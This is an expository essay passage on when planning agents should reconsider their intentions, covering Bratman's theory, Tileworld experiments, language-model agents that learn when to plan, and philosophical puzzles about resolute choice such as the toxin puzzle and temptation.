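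Her check misses one useful item and picks out ten useless ones. A better check would make fewer mistakes, but Bratman and colleagues give a reason why none could be perfect. If a check picked out an option only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, she could switch as soon as it succeeded, without deliberating. She needs to deliberate only because no quick test gets every case right.

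Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes her reconsider a plan, and bold when she rejects the option without reconsidering. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty display and takes a replacement picture tube because she assumes the old one has burnt out.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
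|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the comparison took more time than it was worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, she has lost time and changed nothing |
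| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | Ignores the spare | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Ignores the spare | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would keep her from important work | Ignores the spare | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie fits the inferior tube, though she would have chosen the better one if she had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues say this doesn't count against her design, because thinking about it and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

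A designer can reduce one kind of mistake only by risking more of the other. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever she finds an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste her time. If the differences between tubes are tiny, she should ignore any spares and accept that she will occasionally miss a better one.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually tune the override herself, making it less sensitive if she deliberates fruitlessly too often and more sensitive if she notices too many missed opportunities. But missed opportunities are harder to notice than fruitless deliberation. Rosie knows when she has reconsidered and kept her plan, but she may never find out that a spare was better if she didn't look at it. An agent who learns only from the mistakes she notices could therefore become too bold.

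### Tileworld

In the examples about Rosie, Bratman and colleagues stipulate what she finds and whether her response is worthwhile. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, made it possible to measure whether a response is worthwhile by building a simulated world in which researchers can adjust both the agent and its surroundings. They expected the best strategy to depend on the kind of world the agent is in.

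In the original Tileworld, an agent moves around a square grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth some number of points, which the agent gets by filling it. Holes appear and disappear while the agent works, so a better target may appear when the agent is halfway to another.

Cariani describes two methods that Pollack and Ringuette considered for the deliberation stage. The simpler one picks the hole with the highest score. The other calculates a "likely value" for each hole *h*:

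$$LV(h)=\frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Here *a* is the agent, *n* is the number of tiles the hole needs, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are tiles that could fill it. The formula counts the distance between the hole and each tile twice, roughly as if the agent went from the hole to the tile and back. The result is an estimate of points per step.

The override compares only scores, and reopens the plan if the new hole's score exceeds the current target's by more than a threshold *v*. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 10 points, five steps away, with a suitable tile two steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 10/(5 + 4) = 1.11. A hole worth 14 points then opens 12 steps away, with a tile three steps from it. With a threshold of 3, the four-point difference triggers deliberation. But the new hole's likely value is only 14/(12 + 6) = 0.78,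 so the agent keeps its plan and wastes the time it spent deliberating.

The same threshold can make the agent miss a better hole. Suppose a hole worth 12 points opens two steps away, with a tile one step from it. Its likely value is 12/(2 + 2) = 3. Its score is only two points higher than the current target's, so the override isn't triggered and the agent keeps walking towards a target with little more than a third of the likely value. Lowering the threshold to 1 would correct this mistake, but the agent would then stop to consider many more holes that are far away.

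### When commitment pays

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified Tileworld for the experiments in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They removed the tiles, so the agent could fill a hole just by reaching it. They let it see the whole grid and made it plan a route to one hole at a time. They then varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Their bold agent finished each plan before making another, their cautious agent reconsidered at every step, and others fell in between.

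When planning took a long time, the bold agent did best. As planning took less time, the cautious agent caught up in worlds that changed quickly. Kinny and Georgeff also tried a bold agent that made a new plan if its target disappeared, and it beat the more cautious agents in every setting they tested. Later summaries often leave this result out. Cariani, for instance, reports that stubborn agents (his term for bold ones) do best in worlds that change slowly and cautious agents in worlds that change very quickly.

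The omission makes caution look more useful than it is. In a fast world, a bold agent that never replans on the way often walks to a hole that has already disappeared. A cautious agent avoids this mistake, but so does a bold agent that reconsiders only when its target disappears. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the first bold agent behaves as if blindly committed, and the second is closer to single-minded.

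Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* returned to the original idea of a filter and tested it in a richer Tileworld. The first version had given the agent little to deliberate about, because its only goal was to fill holes and it got the same score however it filled them. Pollack added fuel, a gas station and a goal of stockpiling tiles. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and the agent earned more points when they matched. It could also carry several tiles at once, but this used fuel faster.

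The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before completing its plan. Pollack ran each combination 51 times, for a total of 7,854 runs. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks of the simulated clock, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

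More committed agents generally did better. As the world changed faster, the advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed one rose and then fell. The *t* statistic for the difference was 1.12 at the slowest rate, 7.00 at rate 20 and 0.71 at rate 60, the fastest. The difference was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest.

Pollack explains this pattern by two effects that grow with the rate of change. A filter saves little in a slow world, because few new options turn up and the agent has time to consider them, but it saves more as options become more frequent and time gets shorter. In a faster world the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good one is more serious. Beyond the peak, the losses from missed opportunities grow faster than the savings.

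The results do not rule out an effect of commitment in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest, the agents sometimes had time to finish everything, so scores varied widely between runs, and this variation could hide a real advantage. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly all their tasks, which left little room for a difference.

Pollack found an advantage for commitment at every rate of change, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent could match the committed one. The experiments used different tasks and different kinds of commitment, and their rates of change may not be comparable. Planning time alone could account for much of the difference, because reconsidering at every step has no drawback if an agent can make a new plan instantly. The case for commitment in these worlds is therefore strongest when thinking takes time that the agent could use for something else, as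 Bratman's argument from limited resources would predict.

### Timers, thresholds and metareasoning

Reconsidering every ten steps is about the simplest rule an agent can follow, since it needs no test for which changes matter. Cariani objects that the passage of time is not itself a reason to think again. An agent walking towards a valuable hole should ignore a small one that has just opened but pay attention to a much bigger one, however recently it last reconsidered. A fixed interval does not distinguish between these cases, though it may work tolerably well if important changes come at a steady rate.

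A score threshold responds to what has changed, but Cariani thinks it is too closely tied to one task. Suppose the agent only has to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 98 and is walking to a ten-point hole twelve steps away when a two-point hole opens right beside the agent. The small hole would bring it to 100 at once, but the agent would ignore it under this rule because its score is eight points lower.

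An override could compare how desirable the two options are overall, taking account of everything the agent cares about. This gives the right answer for the two-point hole. A minor difficulty is that the designer has to adjust the threshold if the scale used to measure desirability changes. Cariani's main objection is that working out overall desirability is what the agent does when it deliberates, so an override that has to do this first saves almost no computation.

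Metareasoning offers a way to estimate whether deliberation is worthwhile without carrying it out. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, treat deliberation as an action that competes with the next step of the current plan. They start from Russell and Wefald's work on the value of computation and reduce it to a simple test for Tileworld. The agent carries on with its plan if

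$$\text{distance to target} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated new holes since it last deliberated}}$$

and otherwise it deliberates. The more holes have opened, the closer the nearest one is likely to be. The agent estimates the number of new holes from the rate at which they usually appear, which Schut and Wooldridge supply in advance.

Suppose a hole opens every five steps and the average distance to a square stays at about 10 steps. An agent sets off for a target 20 steps away. After three steps it has 17 to go and expects 0.6 new holes. The remaining distance now exceeds the limit of 10/0.6, or about 16.7, so the agent stops to reconsider. If the target had been only ten steps away, the distance would have stayed below the limit all the way, and the agent would have gone there without reconsidering. How long the agent waits before reconsidering therefore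 depends on how far it still has to go.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide, with 25 trials of 15,000 steps each. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, and lost to it at higher rates. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it had to plan again after every move. The adaptive agent was then about as effective as the bold one, but made far fewer moves.

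These results support letting the agent adjust its own commitment, but Schut and Wooldridge did not test an important alternative, an agent that was bold except when its target disappeared. Their bold agent never replanned on the way, a weakness it shared with Kinny and Georgeff's basic bold agent. Some of the adaptive agent's advantage may therefore come from abandoning holes that no longer existed, which doesn't require metareasoning.

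The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a long planning period, so the agent needs to replan sooner. But each reconsideration also takes more time when planning is longer, which is a reason to reconsider less often. Their general theory subtracts a penalty for the time used from the value of deliberation, but the simple test they used in Tileworld omits this penalty.

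Cariani objects that this test leaves out too much, including the scores of the holes and how close the new ones are. Ignoring the scores did no harm in Schut and Wooldridge's experiment, where every hole was worth 10 points, but it would matter in Pollack and Ringuette's Tileworld, where scores vary. Cariani also doubts that the test counts as metareasoning, since the agent only compares two rough facts about its surroundings. He makes the same general criticism of the metareasoning approach, in which he includes later work by Marc van Zee and Thomas Icard. The label seems less important than whether the rule works. A designer may need a theory of metareasoning to find a good shortcut, even if the agent can use the shortcut without one.

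In *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*, Boella (2002) uses metareasoning to explain why an agent has commitments at all. The agent starts with several rough plans and an upper and lower limit on the value of each. As it fills in the details, the limits move closer together and it discards plans that cannot be the best. But the delay lowers the value of whatever it finally does. The agent stops refining its plans when a weighted average of the upper and lower limits would no longer improve.

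Suppose the remaining plans are worth between 4 and 12, and the agent gives equal weight to the two limits, for an average of 8. Another round of planning would narrow the range to between 6 and 11, an average of 8.5. If the delay lowers every plan's value by 1, the average would be 7.5, which is less than 8, so the agent should stop planning and act. If the delay lowers it by only 0.2, the average would be 8.3, so the agent should continue planning.

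The plan an agent has when it stops planning becomes its intention. Boella argues that this accounts for commitment without adding a separate attitude to the agent's beliefs and desires. The agent doesn't look for alternatives because it has judged that further planning would not be worthwhile. This reasonably explains why it doesn't reconsider for now, but the judgment depends on what the agent knew at the time, and new information can make further planning worthwhile again. Boella's agent would still need a way to tell, using little computation, which new information might do so.

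### Using what the agent already knows

Cariani proposes that the override should look only at features the agent can know for free or almost for free. He calls the factors that make an option desirable its determinants. In Tileworld these include a hole's score and its distance. The agent reconsiders if a new option is better than the current one by a large enough margin on at least one determinant that it already knows:

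$$d_i(\text{new option})-d_i(\text{current option})>\tau_i$$

Each determinant *dᵢ* has its own threshold τᵢ. The agent never stops to investigate a feature it doesn't know. For example, if it can see a hole's score only from nearby, it ignores the score until it is close enough to see it. It also compares a new option only with its current answer to the same question, so it weighs a new hole against the hole it is heading for, not against its plan to refuel.

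The score threshold is a special case of this rule. The rule can also handle the agent that needs two more points, provided its designer treats finishing the task as a separate determinant. Cariani suggests that an agent might even use a rough model of its own preferences for the override and save its full preferences for deliberation. He takes the idea from explainable AI, where researchers sometimes use a simple program to explain approximately how a more complicated one makes decisions.

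Cariani recommends testing the rule in simulations, but a few example holes can show some of its strengths and weaknesses. The agent's current target is still a hole worth 10 points, five steps away, with a tile two steps from the hole. Suppose the agent reconsiders if another hole is worth more than three points more, or if either distance is more than two steps shorter.

| New hole | Score | Distance | Tile to hole | Likely value (current: 1.11) | Score rule | Cariani's rule |
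|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 14 | 12 | 3 | 0.78 | Reconsider | Reconsider |
| Near | 12 | 2 | 1 | 3.00 | Ignore | Reconsider |
| Fairly near | 12 | 3 | 1 | 2.40 | Ignore | Ignore |

Cariani's rule picks up the near hole, which the score rule misses. Both rules waste time on the distant hole. Both also miss the fairly near hole, although it is worth more than twice as much per step as the current target. That hole is somewhat better in every respect, but no single improvement is large enough to trigger either rule, and neither adds the improvements together.

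The designer could lower the thresholds, or add likely value as another determinant. Adding likely value would work well in Tileworld, where it is easy to calculate, but the override would then repeat the calculation made in deliberation. Cariani quotes Pollack and Ringuette's remark that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. When an overall comparison takes a lot of computation, the agent can't use likely value this way, and under Cariani's rule it will sometimes overlook an option that is better in many small ways.

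Adding determinants also increases the chance of a false alarm. If there are ten, and each independently triggers reconsideration for 5% of the options that aren't worth considering, the agent will stop for about 40% of them. Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but makes the agent miss more good options. Cariani's proposal helps a designer decide what the override should depend on. Setting the thresholds still requires knowing how often options turn up and how long deliberation takes, which is the same information an agent tries to use in metareasoning.

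### Replanning compared with a complete strategy

These experiments compare ways of reconsidering with each other, but they do not measure how far any of the agents falls short of an optimal one. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure this gap by computing a complete strategy for the simplified Tileworld. An agent with such a strategy would have nothing to reconsider.

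On a grid *n* squares wide, the agent can be in any of *n*² places, and each square may or may not contain a hole. The number of situations is therefore

$$n^2\,2^{n^2}$$

This number is about a million for a grid four squares wide and 839 million for one five squares wide, which was roughly the largest grid Simari and Parsons thought they could solve directly. It is more than 10¹⁶ at seven squares and has 124 digits at 20.

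Simari and Parsons therefore had to approximate for larger grids. One method solved the problem as if only the nearest one, two or three holes existed. Another used a window seven squares wide that moved with the agent and combined the solutions for four smaller grids. They compared these approximations with an adaptive planner from Schut's work.

On the seven-square grid, the best approximation, which considered the three nearest holes, did better than the planner even when planning took no time. But on the 20-square grid, with a planning time of two steps, the planner did far better in slow worlds and was never worse in faster ones. The window let its agent see only three squares in each direction, while the planner could choose a target anywhere on the grid.

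Simari and Parsons describe the work as preliminary and their approximations as somewhat crude, so a better approximation might beat the planner on larger grids too. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent that imitates the unbounded optimiser by computing the best strategy for a badly simplified problem can do worse than one that makes an ordinary plan for the real problem and changes it when necessary.

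### Language-model agents

Cariani argues that faster computers could let an agent deliberate about everything in narrow tasks, but not in open-ended ones, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation or planning how to finish a partly written script. Agents built on language models take on open-ended tasks like these, and they have to generate more text for each new plan.

A common method called ReAct prompts the model to reason before every action, so it resembles the cautious agent in Tileworld. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Davide Paglieri and colleagues found that planning before every action used a lot of computation and worsened results on long tasks, while never planning also limited the agents' performance. An agent that never plans is different from a bold one, which makes a plan and keeps to it.

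Paglieri and colleagues then trained models to decide when to plan. They first showed the models examples of agents that planned at some steps and not at others, then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' timing. In Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, the resulting agents learned from less experience and achieved difficult goals more consistently. The agents could also follow plans written by people, and did better with these than on their own.

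Constant planning uses a lot of computation, but more surprisingly, it can also make an agent perform worse. In Tileworld, a cautious agent loses little by reconsidering when planning takes no time, because it compares its options accurately each time. A language model may produce a different plan each time even when nothing important has changed, and so abandon half-finished work. If so, these agents will still need to commit to plans even when planning takes little computation, unless they also get better at comparing a new plan with the one they already have.

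## Whether having a plan is a reason to keep it

Researchers who build artificial agents can judge commitment by its results, such as the points an agent collects in Tileworld. A person can also ask whether having made a decision gives her a reason to keep to it. Suppose the courier decided this morning to do the north bank first. At noon she has a free minute, thinks it over, and sees that she would now do better to start with the south bank. Her plan can no longer save her that thinking. Does her earlier decision still give her any reason to start with the north bank?

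### Creating reasons by deciding

One possible answer is that deciding on an option adds to the case for it. Suppose a driver can go to the north bank of a river, which is worth 5 to her, or the south bank, which is worth 7, and deciding on either adds 3 to its value. If she decides on the north bank by mistake, it becomes worth 8, and she is right to go there. She could give herself a reason to drive into the river in the same way. Bratman calls this the bootstrapping problem, because people could create reasons just by making up their minds.

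The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* discusses a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he kills his rival. If intending an end gave him a reason to take the necessary means, he would have a reason to commit murder.

Acting on a decision can create new reasons to keep it. Once the courier has told her customers on the north bank to expect her before lunch, she will let them down if she changes course. Someone who has bought a non-refundable plane ticket has a reason to fly that he lacked before. Bratman calls this the snowball effect. These reasons come from the waiting customers and the price of the ticket, but the bootstrapping problem is about whether the decision alone creates a reason.

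To avoid the problem, Bratman denies that an intention is one more consideration to weigh. He calls intentions "framework reasons", which determine the options a person considers and matter only because people who plan get more of what they want overall. The courier's decision could have kept her from comparing 5 with 7, but once she compares them, it adds nothing to either number.

### Judging habits by their results

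A person can therefore be right, as Rosie the repair robot was, to carry out a plan that she would have dropped if she had reconsidered it. Bratman gives the example of someone who has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds, on arriving at the theatre, that the tickets cost more than he expected. He would have had to reconsider to satisfy the consistency norm if he had learned that he could not get in at all, but not if he had found another reason to see the play. The higher price falls between these cases, giving him some reason to reconsider, but not always enough.

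For someone who has already planned his evening, switching to a concert might not be worth the trouble of rethinking the plan, and he can't find out without doing much of that rethinking. In practice, people rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate. Their habits lead them to notice some news and ignore the rest.

Bratman therefore judges people's habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering their plans, in what he calls a two-tier account. Such a habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of the person's desires is good enough. If a reasonable habit leads someone to keep a plan on a particular occasion, keeping it is reasonable too. Acting on the plan is then reasonable if it was also reasonable to form the intention. This last condition blocks bootstrapping, in which a foolish decision would become reasonable just because the person stuck to it.

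A habit of keeping plans also affects other people. If a friend knows that you rarely reconsider a lunch date, she will be more willing to make one with you and to go out of her way to keep it. Likewise, someone who knows that she finishes what she starts has more reason to put up with the dull first months of writing a book.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had already raised a difficulty for moral theories with this structure. A rule-utilitarian believes that people should keep promises because following that rule has good consequences. Suppose he has made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking the promise would do more good than keeping it. If he keeps it anyway, Smart accuses him of "superstitious rule-worship", because he cares about the rule only for its consequences but follows it even when the consequences are worse.

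The playgoer could be guilty of habit-worship in the same way. A good habit might lead him into the theatre even when it is obvious to him that switching to the concert would be better, after allowing for the trouble. Bratman responds by restricting the two-tier account to cases where it is not obvious that reconsidering would be worthwhile. If it is obvious to someone, and he has no special reason to distrust his judgment, he must reconsider, whatever his habits.

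Bratman grants that a good habit would usually include this exception anyway. He doesn't rely on this, because people without the exception may do better in some situations. He therefore can't justify his restriction by results alone, and a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka shows how much someone could lose by following it.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You need not drink it to be paid, and the money would arrive hours before the time for drinking.

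Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness −5. You would gladly drink the toxin for the money, since you would come out 95 ahead. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will make you 5 worse off in both cases. You will therefore have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight. If you are sure that you won't drink, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

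The economist and philosopher Edward McClennen discussed a stricter version of the toxin puzzle, in which a machine also checks whether you are capable of carrying out the plan. He thought you should be a resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and then follows it, provided that both the earlier and the later self can expect to gain from this policy. A resolute chooser forms the intention, gets the money and drinks the toxin.

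McClennen thought that Bratman's theory led to this result. Bratman values stable intentions partly because they help a person coordinate with her future self, and the toxin puzzle looks like such a coordination problem. A habit of not reconsidering would be worth 95 here. Bratman replied that when the afternoon comes, it will be obvious that drinking is silly. His restriction then applies, so you should reconsider and not drink the toxin. Since you can foresee this, you do not get the million.

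McClennen and Bratman disagree about whether the benefits of a policy justify each act it requires. McClennen thinks they do. Bratman thinks that a person who can see both the policy and the act must also ask whether the act itself is justified, and he accepts that this means losing the money. His position is less strange than it sounds, because the billionaire is paying for a state of mind, and someone rich enough could pay people to have almost any state of mind, however unreasonable.

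Bratman conjectured in 1992 that McClennen's unrestricted version might nevertheless suit the design of an artificial planner. The charge of rule-worship applies to someone who judges both the rule and the act by their results, but a designer judges only the rule. She can build in whichever strategy for reconsidering plans works best in the long run, with or without an exception for obvious cases. If the machine often received offers like the billionaire's, a design that always carried out its plans would earn 95 each time, and one that reconsidered would earn nothing.

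This division of labour works only if the machine does not itself evaluate whether its strategy is justified. Bratman calls an agent reflective if it seeks a justification for its acts as well as for its rules. An artificial planner that did this would have the same difficulty as a person deciding whether to drink from the vial.

### A preference that flips and flips back

In the toxin puzzle, you always most want the money without the illness. Bratman's other main test case, which Alberts summarises in *Bratman on Intending*, involves a change of preference. Ann likes beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but she knows she can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. She also knows that after the first beer she will prefer a second beer to the book, and that later in the evening she will prefer the book again.

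Ordinary impatience does not explain the flip. Suppose a beer is worth 4 to Ann and the book 10, and she reads two hours after dinner. Suppose also that she values everything 10% less for each hour she has to wait, which economists call exponential discounting. At dinner the beer is worth 4 and the book 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Ten hours earlier, both values are smaller by a factor of 0.9¹⁰, at about 1.4 and 2.8. The book is worth roughly twice as much as the beer at both times, so her preference stays the same.

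Present bias, a different pattern, can produce the flip. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes an agent who multiplies whatever happens now by a factor *b* greater than 1. Suppose *b* is 3 and there is no hourly discount. In the morning, Ann values the second beer at 4 and the book at 10. At dinner the beer is immediate, so she values it at 12 and still values the book at 10. After dinner the beer is in the past and she wishes she could read.

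Now suppose she decides in the morning whether to have dinner at a pub or at a café that serves no beer. At that point she values one beer and the book at 14, the café and the book at 10, and two beers and no book at 8.

A naive agent assumes that her future self won't be biased. Ann goes to the pub expecting 14, orders the second beer and ends up with 8. A sophisticated agent predicts her own bias and plans around it. This idea goes back to Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which describes two ways to do so. The agent can bind herself in advance, perhaps by taking only enough money for one beer. If she can't, she should choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. A sophisticated Ann knows she won't stop at one beer, so she goes to the café and gets 10. A resolute agent goes to the pub, has one beer, leaves and gets 14.

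Sophistication helps Ann here, as it usually helps people who put off unpleasant work. Suppose a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, and its writer has *b* equal to 2. On Thursday, doing it now feels like 2 and doing it on Friday looks like 1.5, so a naive writer waits. On Friday, doing it now feels like 3 and Saturday looks like 2.25, so he waits again. A sophisticated writer foresees on Thursday that if he waits, he will end up working on Saturday. Since 2.25 is more than 2, he writes the report on Thursday.

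Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a sophisticated agent never incurs more than *b* times the lowest possible cost of a task, while a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When the agents are collecting rewards instead, the naive one always gets at least 1/*b* of the best possible total, but the sophisticated one may get an exponentially small share, so knowing one's own weakness does not guarantee doing well.

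### Is resolute choice rational?

At every stage of the evening, Ann would rather have one beer and the book than no beer and the book. If she follows the sophisticated plan, she goes to the café and has the book but no beer, which is worse by her own preferences than what she could have had. This seems to support resolute choice. But resolute choice requires her to act at the pub against what she then prefers, and it is hard to say why she should. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) poses the challenge that the perspective of the person acting ought surely to determine what it is rational for her to do.

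The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that when the time comes to carry out a resolution, a person should ask whether keeping it will leave her worse off than if she had never made it. If not, she should keep it. Without her resolution, Ann would have gone to the café, and even after her first beer she is glad she didn't, so she should stop at one. By the same test, she should drink the toxin, because being ill with a million dollars is better than never having formed the intention.

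*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) contains a strong objection to using this test on temptation. Gauthier developed the test for cases like that of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Both would gain from helping each other, but the one whose crop ripens first has no reason to return the favour unless he is the kind of person who keeps his word. His preferences stay the same, so he can see at every stage that being such a person is good for him. Ann's preferences change, and at dinner the strategy she thinks best is one in which she goes to the pub and has two beers.

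Gauthier noted that someone who wants a second beer tonight may still want to stop at one tomorrow. He suggested that she should act on that second preference tonight as well. But tonight she would think it even better to have the second beer and stop at one on every other night. Unless she values consistency for its own sake, she has no reason to prefer always stopping at one.

McClennen's argument treats Ann at different times as partners who all gain from cooperating. The analogy is weak. If the dinner-time Ann is a separate partner, she never agreed to the morning's arrangement. If she is the same person, she has changed her mind, and people who change their minds don't normally have to keep acting on their old preferences. Bratman makes a related objection in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), that the morning self no longer exists at dinner and so cannot respond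 if the later self breaks the bargain.

These objections weaken Gauthier's argument much more in cases of temptation than in the toxin puzzle, where preferences stay fixed, as they do for the farmers. His argument therefore supports drinking the toxin better than it supports stopping at one beer, though most people find the first absurd and the second sensible.

Another possibility is that Ann's preference at dinner misrepresents what she cares about. If she has really wanted to read all along and the first beer has confused her, she should stop at one simply because that serves her real aims. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* favours this explanation, which makes resolute choice unnecessary. But the explanation doesn't always support keeping the earlier resolution. A woman who resolved to give birth without pain relief and asks for an epidural during labour may understand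 what she wants better than she did when she made the resolution.

### Resolutions and regret

The philosopher Richard Holton also thinks that temptation distorts judgment. According to *How Temptation Works* (Schwenkler, 2024), he believes that people who expect to give in start to think that giving in is worthwhile, because otherwise they would have to regard themselves as stupid. If so, Ann's judgment at dinner is a poor guide, and she needs a way to act without consulting it. Holton's solution is a resolution, which combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let later inclinations deflect the first.

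Holton's example is Homer, who resolves to run every morning. When the alarm goes off, Homer is warm and the plan seems less attractive. If he thought about it, he would rationally decide to stay in bed, given how things then look to him. So he gets up without thinking about it. For Holton, willpower is largely the effort of refusing to reopen the question, and refusing can be rational even when reopening it would rationally lead to a different decision.

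This gives Ann a way to stop at one beer, but it offers little support for drinking the toxin. A person could perhaps drink it by refusing to think. But a resolution guards against a judgment that temptation is likely to corrupt, and the judgment that drinking the toxin is pointless isn't corrupt.

Holton's advice is also incomplete, because people often do reconsider. Homer can't refuse to reconsider in all circumstances, since he should stay at home if he has hurt his ankle. So he has to leave the question slightly open, and a mild cold can seem like a good enough reason to stay in a warm bed. Schwenkler adds that people can break a decision without reopening it. He describes spending a morning set aside for writing on coffee, email and formatting a bibliography, while believing that he is getting on with the paper. If Ann resolves only "not to drink too much to read", she can tell herself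 that a small second glass doesn't count. Refusing to reconsider won't help her, because she thinks she is keeping her resolution.

Bratman looked for a rule that would still apply when Ann does think again. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he proposed the "no-regret condition". Other things being equal, a person who now prefers to abandon her plan should still stick to it if she would later be glad she had stuck to it and would later regret having abandoned it.

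Ann meets both conditions. After dinner she will be glad to be reading, or sorry that she can't. In the toxin case, someone who drinks the toxin won't be glad she did when she is lying ill, since the money was already hers before she drank, and someone who doesn't drink it won't wish she had. The conditions therefore separate the two cases as most people's intuitions do.

| Approach | Toxin | Second beer |
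|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | Assumes she will drink, so may get the money if the test is only for the intention, then does not drink | Goes to the pub and has it |
| Sophisticated choice | Foresees that she won't drink, so cannot form the intention and gets nothing | Goes to the café, or binds herself in advance |
| Resolute choice | Forms the intention, gets the money and drinks | Stops at one |
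| Holton's resolutions | Little reason to refuse to think again | Stops at one by not reopening the question |
| No-regret condition | Should not drink, so cannot rationally form the intention | Stops at one even if she reopens the question |

Alberts objects that Bratman lets someone collect the money by intending on Monday to drink the toxin, and then not drink it on Wednesday. Alberts argues that if she knows all along that she won't drink, she never intended to. This is a good point about intention, but it does not count against the condition. A person who knows that she should not drink when the time comes cannot rationally plan to, and Bratman had already concluded in 1992 that she would miss out on the money.

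A more serious worry is that regret may not be a reliable guide. Schwenkler points out that tempted people often expect to be very happy with the tempting choice, and are sometimes right. The woman in labour might also have regretted the epidural afterwards, once she had forgotten how bad the pain was, and it isn't clear that she should have let this decide her choice. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) presents a counterexample to the no-regret condition and proposes a test of self-trust instead, in which the later self judges whether the acting self was right to rely on the self who made the plan.

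The condition also needs a justification. At dinner, Ann might ask why she should care more about how she will feel at ten o'clock than about how she feels now.

### Governing oneself over time

Bratman's early defence of stable plans was practical. Hinchman (2017) observes in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that Bratman later based the no-regret condition on a broader account of when an action is fully the agent's own. On this account, Ann wants to govern her own life, over the evening as a whole as well as at each moment, and she does this partly by carrying out her plans.

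Bratman illustrates this with a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who has to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. The values involved are too different to compare, so neither option is better and the two are not exactly equal. He decides to stay, but later reconsiders and decides to leave. Each decision fits something he deeply cares about, so he governs himself at both moments. But Bratman thinks that by switching he governs himself less well over time than if he had stayed.

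To explain why the connection between the two moments matters, Bratman first considered an argument from the function of intentions. Their function is to settle questions, so an agent who governs herself over time lets those questions stay settled. He now finds this inconclusive, since a critic could say that intentions function to settle questions only while the agent still thinks the case for the plan is strong.

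Bratman's main argument compares one person's plans with activities that people share. When people act together, each intends that they succeed partly through the others' intentions, their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Someone who works out before an interview how she will answer certain questions is in a similar position. She expects her later self to carry out the plan because she made it, and to fill in the details in a way that fits, and during the interview she does. The influence runs only forwards in time, but this is also true of the generations who build a cathedral. Bratman argues that a person who follows through is acting "together" with herself, though she is not literally several people, and that this helps to explain why people value following through.

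This gives Ann another thing to weigh, the value of governing her own evening. At dinner the second beer is worth 12 to her and the book 10. If governing her evening is worth 3, stopping at one beer is worth 13, and she can stop without acting against her own judgment. If it is worth only 1, stopping is worth 11 and she will have the second beer. Bratman accepts that other concerns can outweigh the concern for self-governance, so willpower is only sometimes a form of self-governance.

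Bratman argues that the same concern for self-governance over time does not give anyone a reason to drink the toxin. On his view, a plan usually covers the time when the person will look back on it. Ann's later self will approve of her stopping at one, so in stopping she acts together with her earlier and later selves. A person who drinks the toxin acts with the self who made the plan but against the one who will regret it, so her drinking is not self-governance over time. If it were, anyone who valued such self-governance at 6 would have a reason to drink, since the illness is worth −5, and Bratman does not want the answer to depend on these numbers.

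A resolute chooser could reply that this depends on what she looks back on. The next day, ill but rich, she may regret drinking and still be glad she followed the whole plan, because she would not have received the money if she had not been going to drink. Bratman's test applies only to the decision to drink. He needs to explain why that is the right thing to evaluate, and someone who already agrees with McClennen is unlikely to accept his choice.

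### Reasons at each moment

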